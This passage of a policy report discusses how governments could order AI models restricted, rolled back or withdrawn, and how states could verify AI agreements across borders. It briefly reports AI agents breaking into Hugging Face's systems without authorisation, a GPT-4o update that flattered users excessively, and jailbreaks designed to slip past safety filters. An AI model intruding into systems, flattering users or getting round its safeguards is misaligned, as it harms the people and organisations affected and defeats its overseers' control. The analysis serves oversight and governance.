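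Approval also covers only what the reviewers saw, so a new tool could make it out of date, as with the chatbot cleared in March. It is weak evidence of whether the company keeps its other promises, which audits are better at checking. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license the companies themselves, as the government does with national banks. Under her proposal, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter and have to renew it every ten years. The proposal also sets rules on unions, board seats and company ownership, so it would be a much larger change than safety alone requires.

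*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes reports that the administration might create something in between, a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could probably pay better than a government agency, but it would need protection from the companies that funded it.

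For most models, regular audits plus an emergency power to halt them seem a better use of scarce experts than prior approval of every release. Prior approval is most justified for a few abilities, such as help with biological weapons, where one failure could be disastrous and government testers know things that nobody else does.

### Four ways to withdraw a model

The developer has to carry out an order to restrict or withdraw a model, whoever gives it. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams wrote an early plan for this in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They wanted developers to keep control over who can use a model, set up a team in advance for such emergencies, and tell customers in their contracts that access might change. A developer can restrict a model in several ways without withdrawing it completely.

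The company can **limit who uses the model**. If one group of customers is misusing it, the company can block their accounts or keep the model running only for customers it has vetted. The partial return of Mythos 5 in June depended on a list of trusted partners. A developer that already knew which customers ran hospitals or power grids could have offered such a list on the first day.

It can **remove a function**. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gained the ability to run programs on the internet, the company could disconnect that tool. This works well when the danger comes from something attached to the model. A skill the model learned in training is harder to remove. The company can add a filter to block requests that use the skill, but jailbreaks are designed to get past such filters.

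A developer can **roll back to an older model**. In April 2025 OpenAI did this within days after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, flatter users excessively. A rollback keeps the service running and is probably the best choice when a new version introduced the problem. The developer needs to have kept the old version ready, with enough chips to run it. It should also check that the old version doesn't have the same flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on its predecessor.

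If none of these is enough, the developer can **shut the model down** completely. This takes minutes if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, and longer if cloud providers also host it for their customers. Somebody has to confirm that every host has complied. The auditor could do this by sending test requests through each service that used to offer the model and checking that none gets an answer from it.

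A drill would show which of these a company can really do. Once a year, a regulator could ask each developer to move a small share of its traffic to an older model within an hour, without warning the engineers on duty. If they needed a day to find the right files, the drill would reveal that before an emergency.

### Customers who depend on the model

Businesses build products on frontier models, and many would have no replacement ready if a model were withdrawn. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints can probably wait two weeks, but a hospital that uses one to check prescriptions may have a more serious problem, particularly if the staff who used to do the checking have left. Even people with no practical need for a model can resent losing it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers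 within days.

The regulator should weigh the disruption to customers before ordering a pause, and it can reduce that disruption. It could give critical services with their own security a few days' exemption while they switch to another model. Customers can help by testing a second model in advance. But if one developer's model goes offline, its customers will all turn to the same two or three competitors, which may not have enough chips to serve them.

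Withdrawing a model can also hurt defenders against attacks. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers fix them, and during the June suspension, American infrastructure operators lost access to it along with everyone else. That is presumably why the government made its first exceptions for them. An order that let vetted defenders keep access from the start would have protected more people.

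### Models that stay in use, and weights that have escaped

Taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it. If the Commission withdraws a model from European customers under Article 93, the company's engineers in California can still use it to write code and train its successor. The Commerce Department's letter restricted internal use only by nationality, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept using the model. Since the Hugging Face attack came from a model in internal testing, this may be the most important gap in the existing powers.

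The original FRONTIER Act would include internal use in the IVOs' assessments, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use starts. A halt on internal use would be harder to enforce than a halt on public use, because outsiders can't query the model to check whether it is still running. Inspectors would need records of which files the company's servers had loaded and what its chips were doing. A developer might also have good reason to keep running a suspended model under close supervision, since its engineers can't fix a fault without studying it. A suspension order should therefore specify who may use the model and for what.

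Orders to restrict or withdraw a model work poorly once copies of its weights are outside the company. O'Brien, Ee and Williams limited their plan to models that the developer serves from its own systems, because they considered restrictions on openly released models largely unenforceable. A regulator can require a developer to remove the official download and ask websites to delete copies, but it can't delete a file from thousands of private computers. People can also retrain their copies to remove the developer's safeguards.

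If a criminal group steals a model, shutting down the official version inconveniences every honest customer and leaves the thieves with the only working copies. The regulator would usually do better to keep the official version running for defenders, warn the organisations most at risk and find out how the thieves got in. If a company plans to publish a model openly, any intervention should come before release, which is a strong argument for requiring approval for such models even if others need only audits.

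### Keeping the power out of politics

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to punish the company for something unrelated. An administration could suspend a developer that had criticised it, or be lenient with one whose owners were political allies. It might not need to issue any orders, because executives who know what the government could do may avoid criticising it.

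The June case shows why procedure matters even if everyone acted in good faith. The order followed a private company's warning, and no other agency reviewed it. These accounts contain no evidence that the company was trying to harm a competitor, but a company that wanted to do so could use the same route, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

Congress could require the official who orders a suspension to put the reasons in writing and have technical experts from a second agency confirm the danger. The order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, the government should also publish a summary that leaves out the flaw's details. Two weeks would have been enough to test the jailbreak on Fable 5 and find out whether it worked just as well on other companies' models that had stayed online.

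## Verification and response across borders

An order to suspend a model works only if the developer has to obey it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which released its model with the weapons tests half finished, has its staff and servers outside the regulator's country. The regulator can ask for the test logs, but the developer may refuse. The developer's own government may support the refusal, perhaps to protect a leading national company or because the government uses the model itself.

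Governments may need to check a foreign AI developer, for instance to find out whether it finished its tests. They may also need to check that another state is keeping its commitments, such as a promise that nobody on its territory, including its army, will train a model above an agreed size. Checking a state is much harder, because a government that wants to cheat can hide whole sites, order its staff to lie and jail anyone who talks.

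### Checking a company in another country

A foreign regulator's power over a developer comes mostly from its market. The European Commission can demand answers from OpenAI because OpenAI wants to keep selling in the EU. A country with fewer customers has less leverage and may learn about problems late, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

A country with a large market can secure inspections abroad by threatening to restrict access to that market, as the United States did in financial auditing. For years China did not let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board fully inspect the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar those companies' shares from American exchanges if the obstruction lasted three years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the board reported complete access. The threat worked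 because the companies needed American investors. A Chinese AI developer that sells mostly at home would lose much less if it were shut out of the American market.

Home governments can also block access by law. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Read literally, the US Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic also barred unlicensed access by testers working for allied governments. Allies already had little access. The UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's newsletter post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

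Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign testers have white-box access without needing permission. They can remove the safeguards and run their own tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons. But the weights don't show whether the developer finished its own tests before the release, or whether its staff use a more capable model internally.

### What one state can check about another

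Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined which agreements states could verify. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that a state could spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Some of their ratings were:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
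|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings matter because states rarely give up something valuable if their rivals could secretly keep it. Governments took decades to agree to ban chemical weapons, partly because they first had to work out how to verify compliance. They banned biological weapons without a way to verify compliance, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Most governments would probably treat advanced AI more like chemical weapons, since they expect it to affect military power.

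Verification can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what inspections revealed about his security services to attack him. Similarly, an army that depends on AI chips would not want a rival to know where all of them are.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides verification into checking the computing a state declares and looking for computing it hasn't declared. A state can't easily prove that it has no secret data centre, even if it opens its declared ones to inspectors.

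### Five ways to find out

Researchers have proposed five main ways to do this:

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centres and large training runs | Contradictions with other evidence | Leave a site or a run off the list | Low, except for military sites | Possible now |
| Inspections | Missing chips, tampering or undeclared equipment at known sites | Use a site the inspectors don't know about | Moderate | Possible now, but hard to do often |
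| Chip-level records of computing use | Large training runs on chips that supposedly do other work | Tamper with the equipment or disguise the training | High, unless the system protects code and data | Mostly at the research stage |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, secret projects and false records | Employ only loyal staff and threaten the rest | Moderate | Possible now, but reliability is unknown |
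| National intelligence | Hidden sites, chip smuggling and false declarations | Conceal buildings, purchases and communications | High, and without consent | Already in use, but patchy |

**Declarations** prove little by themselves, but they give other states something specific to check. Because the number of AI chips is limited, every chip that a state accounts for leaves fewer for a secret project. However, the accounts have to be very accurate. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the time that 10,000 of these chips would need to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations is

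10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. In a country with a million such chips, an accounting error of 1% would be enough to hide that training run.

Other states would then have to find the missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says outsiders could detect a hidden site with the power of about 10,000 H100s, but it relies on a single analysis for that figure. The paper accepts that nobody has established the smallest site outsiders could detect, and that it hasn't studied deliberate concealment in depth. A state could also divide the chips among several smaller sites.

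**Inspectors** could start work almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Under its proposal, inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

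Visitors to a data centre would see mainly buildings, chips and cables, so Harack and colleagues expect inspections to reveal few secrets, particularly if states keep AI chips away from military bases. Inspection is difficult because there are so many chips. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million for data centres in 2023. Inspectors could check all the hardware at a site once, then return at random and whenever hardware is repaired or something suspicious happens. They could identify individual chips by gluing glitter to them and photographing the pattern.

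**Chip-level records** could show where a chip is and what it does. To check its location, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times its signed reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from a different machine in the right place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and suggests that export controls would be a good place to test it before a wider agreement.

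Finding out what a chip does is harder. A data centre could log all its work and let inspectors rerun a random sample on trusted hardware. If a state split a forbidden training run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors reran 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing all 1,000 would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if inspectors recognised only one in ten of the forbidden jobs they reran, the chance of missing the whole run would rise to 37%.

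Rerunning a job normally exposes the code and the model. To avoid this, Harack and colleagues propose checking jobs in a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure together, though nobody has built one yet. The original data centre would first record a cryptographic fingerprint of each job. Later, the state being inspected would load the actual code and data into the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that the fingerprints match and test whether the job broke the rules. The other government would see only the result.

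States would also need to trust the monitoring equipment. Nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a state could reasonably suspect that a rival's chips contain hidden functions. Simpler devices outside the chip may be easier to trust, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build them in as little as several months. New monitoring functions inside chips would take years to spread.

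Work since then is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that records network traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current in one Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use, unrelated work and training hidden within declared use. A real data centre has thousands of chips, and a state could put far more effort into disguising what they do.

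Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The treaty-grade audits at AAL-4 face the same obstacle. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that better monitoring could be used to spy on people who use chips legitimately.

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full report by MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, therefore describes them as critical if states need verification soon. A large data centre also involves many people besides AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an example treaty from the same institute, mentions hardware vendors and cooling technicians.

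Harack and colleagues are more sceptical, because a state with a lot at stake can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep everyone else away from inspectors. Their objection seems strongest for a small military project in a police state. A project that needs thousands of workers and a chain of foreign suppliers would be much harder to keep secret.

**National intelligence** can find a site that its owner never declared. Satellite images show the size of a data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Spies and hackers may learn more, but publishing their findings may reveal how the government got them. A government could therefore know that a rival is cheating and be unable to prove it to anyone else.

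### What happened when North Korea broke the rules

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for combining these methods. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, camera footage, environmental samples and satellite images. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

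In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA inspectors concluded from samples that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs suggested that it was hiding two waste sites. The IAEA demanded access to the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

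The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on that request. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze held for about eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in October 2006, tested a nuclear bomb. The Council imposed sanctions for the test within a week, thirteen years after the referral.

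Inspectors spotted North Korea's false nuclear declaration in less than a year, but other governments then failed to agree on a response strong enough to change its behaviour. Research on AI verification has the same gap between detection and response. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but leaves the response to later work.

### Why AI is harder to safeguard than plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and measure its radiation. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check such measurements against objective standards, and that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm. A thief can also copy a model's weights without removing the original, so even a perfect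 count of the chips wouldn't show whether the weights had been stolen.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country needs for a bomb, and that number is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The computing power needed for a dangerous model, however, falls as researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency tripled, 10,000 chips could do what used to take 30,000, and an agreement with a 30,000-chip threshold would not cover them.

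Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, don't have to submit their weapons programmes to the International Atomic Energy Agency. These two countries have the most advanced AI developers, so an AI agreement with the same exemption would miss the main risk. Both also have a veto in the UN Security Council, so either could block action against itself if it were referred there.

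Cold War arms control is therefore a better model for those two countries, since the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other as equals. A similar agreement would require a lot of negotiation. The verification protocol of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty was about 500 pages long.

The nuclear comparison works better for supply chains. Making nuclear fuel for weapons and making AI chips both require scarce equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. States could track new chips through these companies even if they knew little about how older ones were being used.

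### From a private warning to sanctions

Suppose British testers find that a foreign developer's model gives serious help with biological weapons, although the developer's government says the model passed its tests. Britain could respond in several ways, from mild to severe.

Britain could begin by privately notifying the developer's government, with enough detail to reproduce the result. The developer could then fix the problem before criminals hear about it, and its government could act without embarrassment. Britain should set a deadline for a reply, since the model stays on sale in the meantime.

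If the two sides disagree about the facts, they could hold a **joint investigation**. Aviation has had rules for this for decades. The country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. If an AI agent attacked a foreign hospital, the hospital's country could lead and the developer's country could supply the records. AI has no such rules, so investigators would need an invitation.

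Other governments can learn from a shared warning what to look for, and they are most likely to be persuaded if they can repeat the test behind it. In September 2026 three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If only the accuser has seen the evidence, other countries may simply side with their allies.

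**Market restrictions** put direct pressure on a developer. South Korea suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 over its handling of personal data, and the app returned in April after the company made changes. Such restrictions, like orders to withdraw a model, do much less once the weights are public.

Export controls could deny the developer new chips, but it would keep those it had. They are also a weak penalty if they stay in place whatever the developer does. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit in November that the restrictions would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). To use chip controls as a response to unsafe behaviour, Washington would have to tell China which controls it would lift and what China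 would have to do first.

**Sanctions** on a company's finances or executives are the most severe of these steps. They can cut a developer off from banks and foreign partners, but may also lead it to stop cooperating with testers. A government should reserve them for deliberate deception or a refusal to stop something very dangerous. Without Security Council backing, sanctions would work only if enough large economies took part.

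### The network of national institutes

An international network of government bodies that study and test AI has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name now includes "measurement, evaluation and science" instead of "safety". Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

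The network can help its members run tests that other countries will accept, which would make a shared warning more credible. But it can't compel a developer to hand over a model, require a member to publish a result, or punish anyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of these institutes would oversee mandatory audits of models, security and company governance. States would have to give the network that authority, and the audits could cover Chinese developers only if China joined.

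### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the talks to include how each country tests advanced models. The White House's announcement does not specify who will run the channel, how it will work or which incidents should trigger a message, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

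Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have.

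Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. No US federal law clearly requires this of frontier developers. Under state laws, reports go to state officials, and the White House task force's October instruction to report rogue behaviour has no statutory basis. A company may also not know what happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so there would have been nothing to report during the attack, even through a perfect channel.

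Neither the US nor China can force the other to send a warning or answer one. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages, like those on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, would at least show that someone was receiving them.

### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports the agreement. At the wider Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).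 He had already said in September that he would not slow American AI development or share the country's technological lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Bessent reported the most specific commitment, saying that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state news agency's account, as quoted by Rediff, was broader and said that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The reported pledge provides for no inspections or penalties, so neither country can use it to compel the other to do anything.

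It would also be very hard to verify. An inspector would need to see how each army's command systems work, and Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to still be hard to check even after five years of effort. But the two governments could exchange information about recent incidents now. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Agreeing there on which incidents require a warning, and who must send it, would probably do more good than another general pledge.
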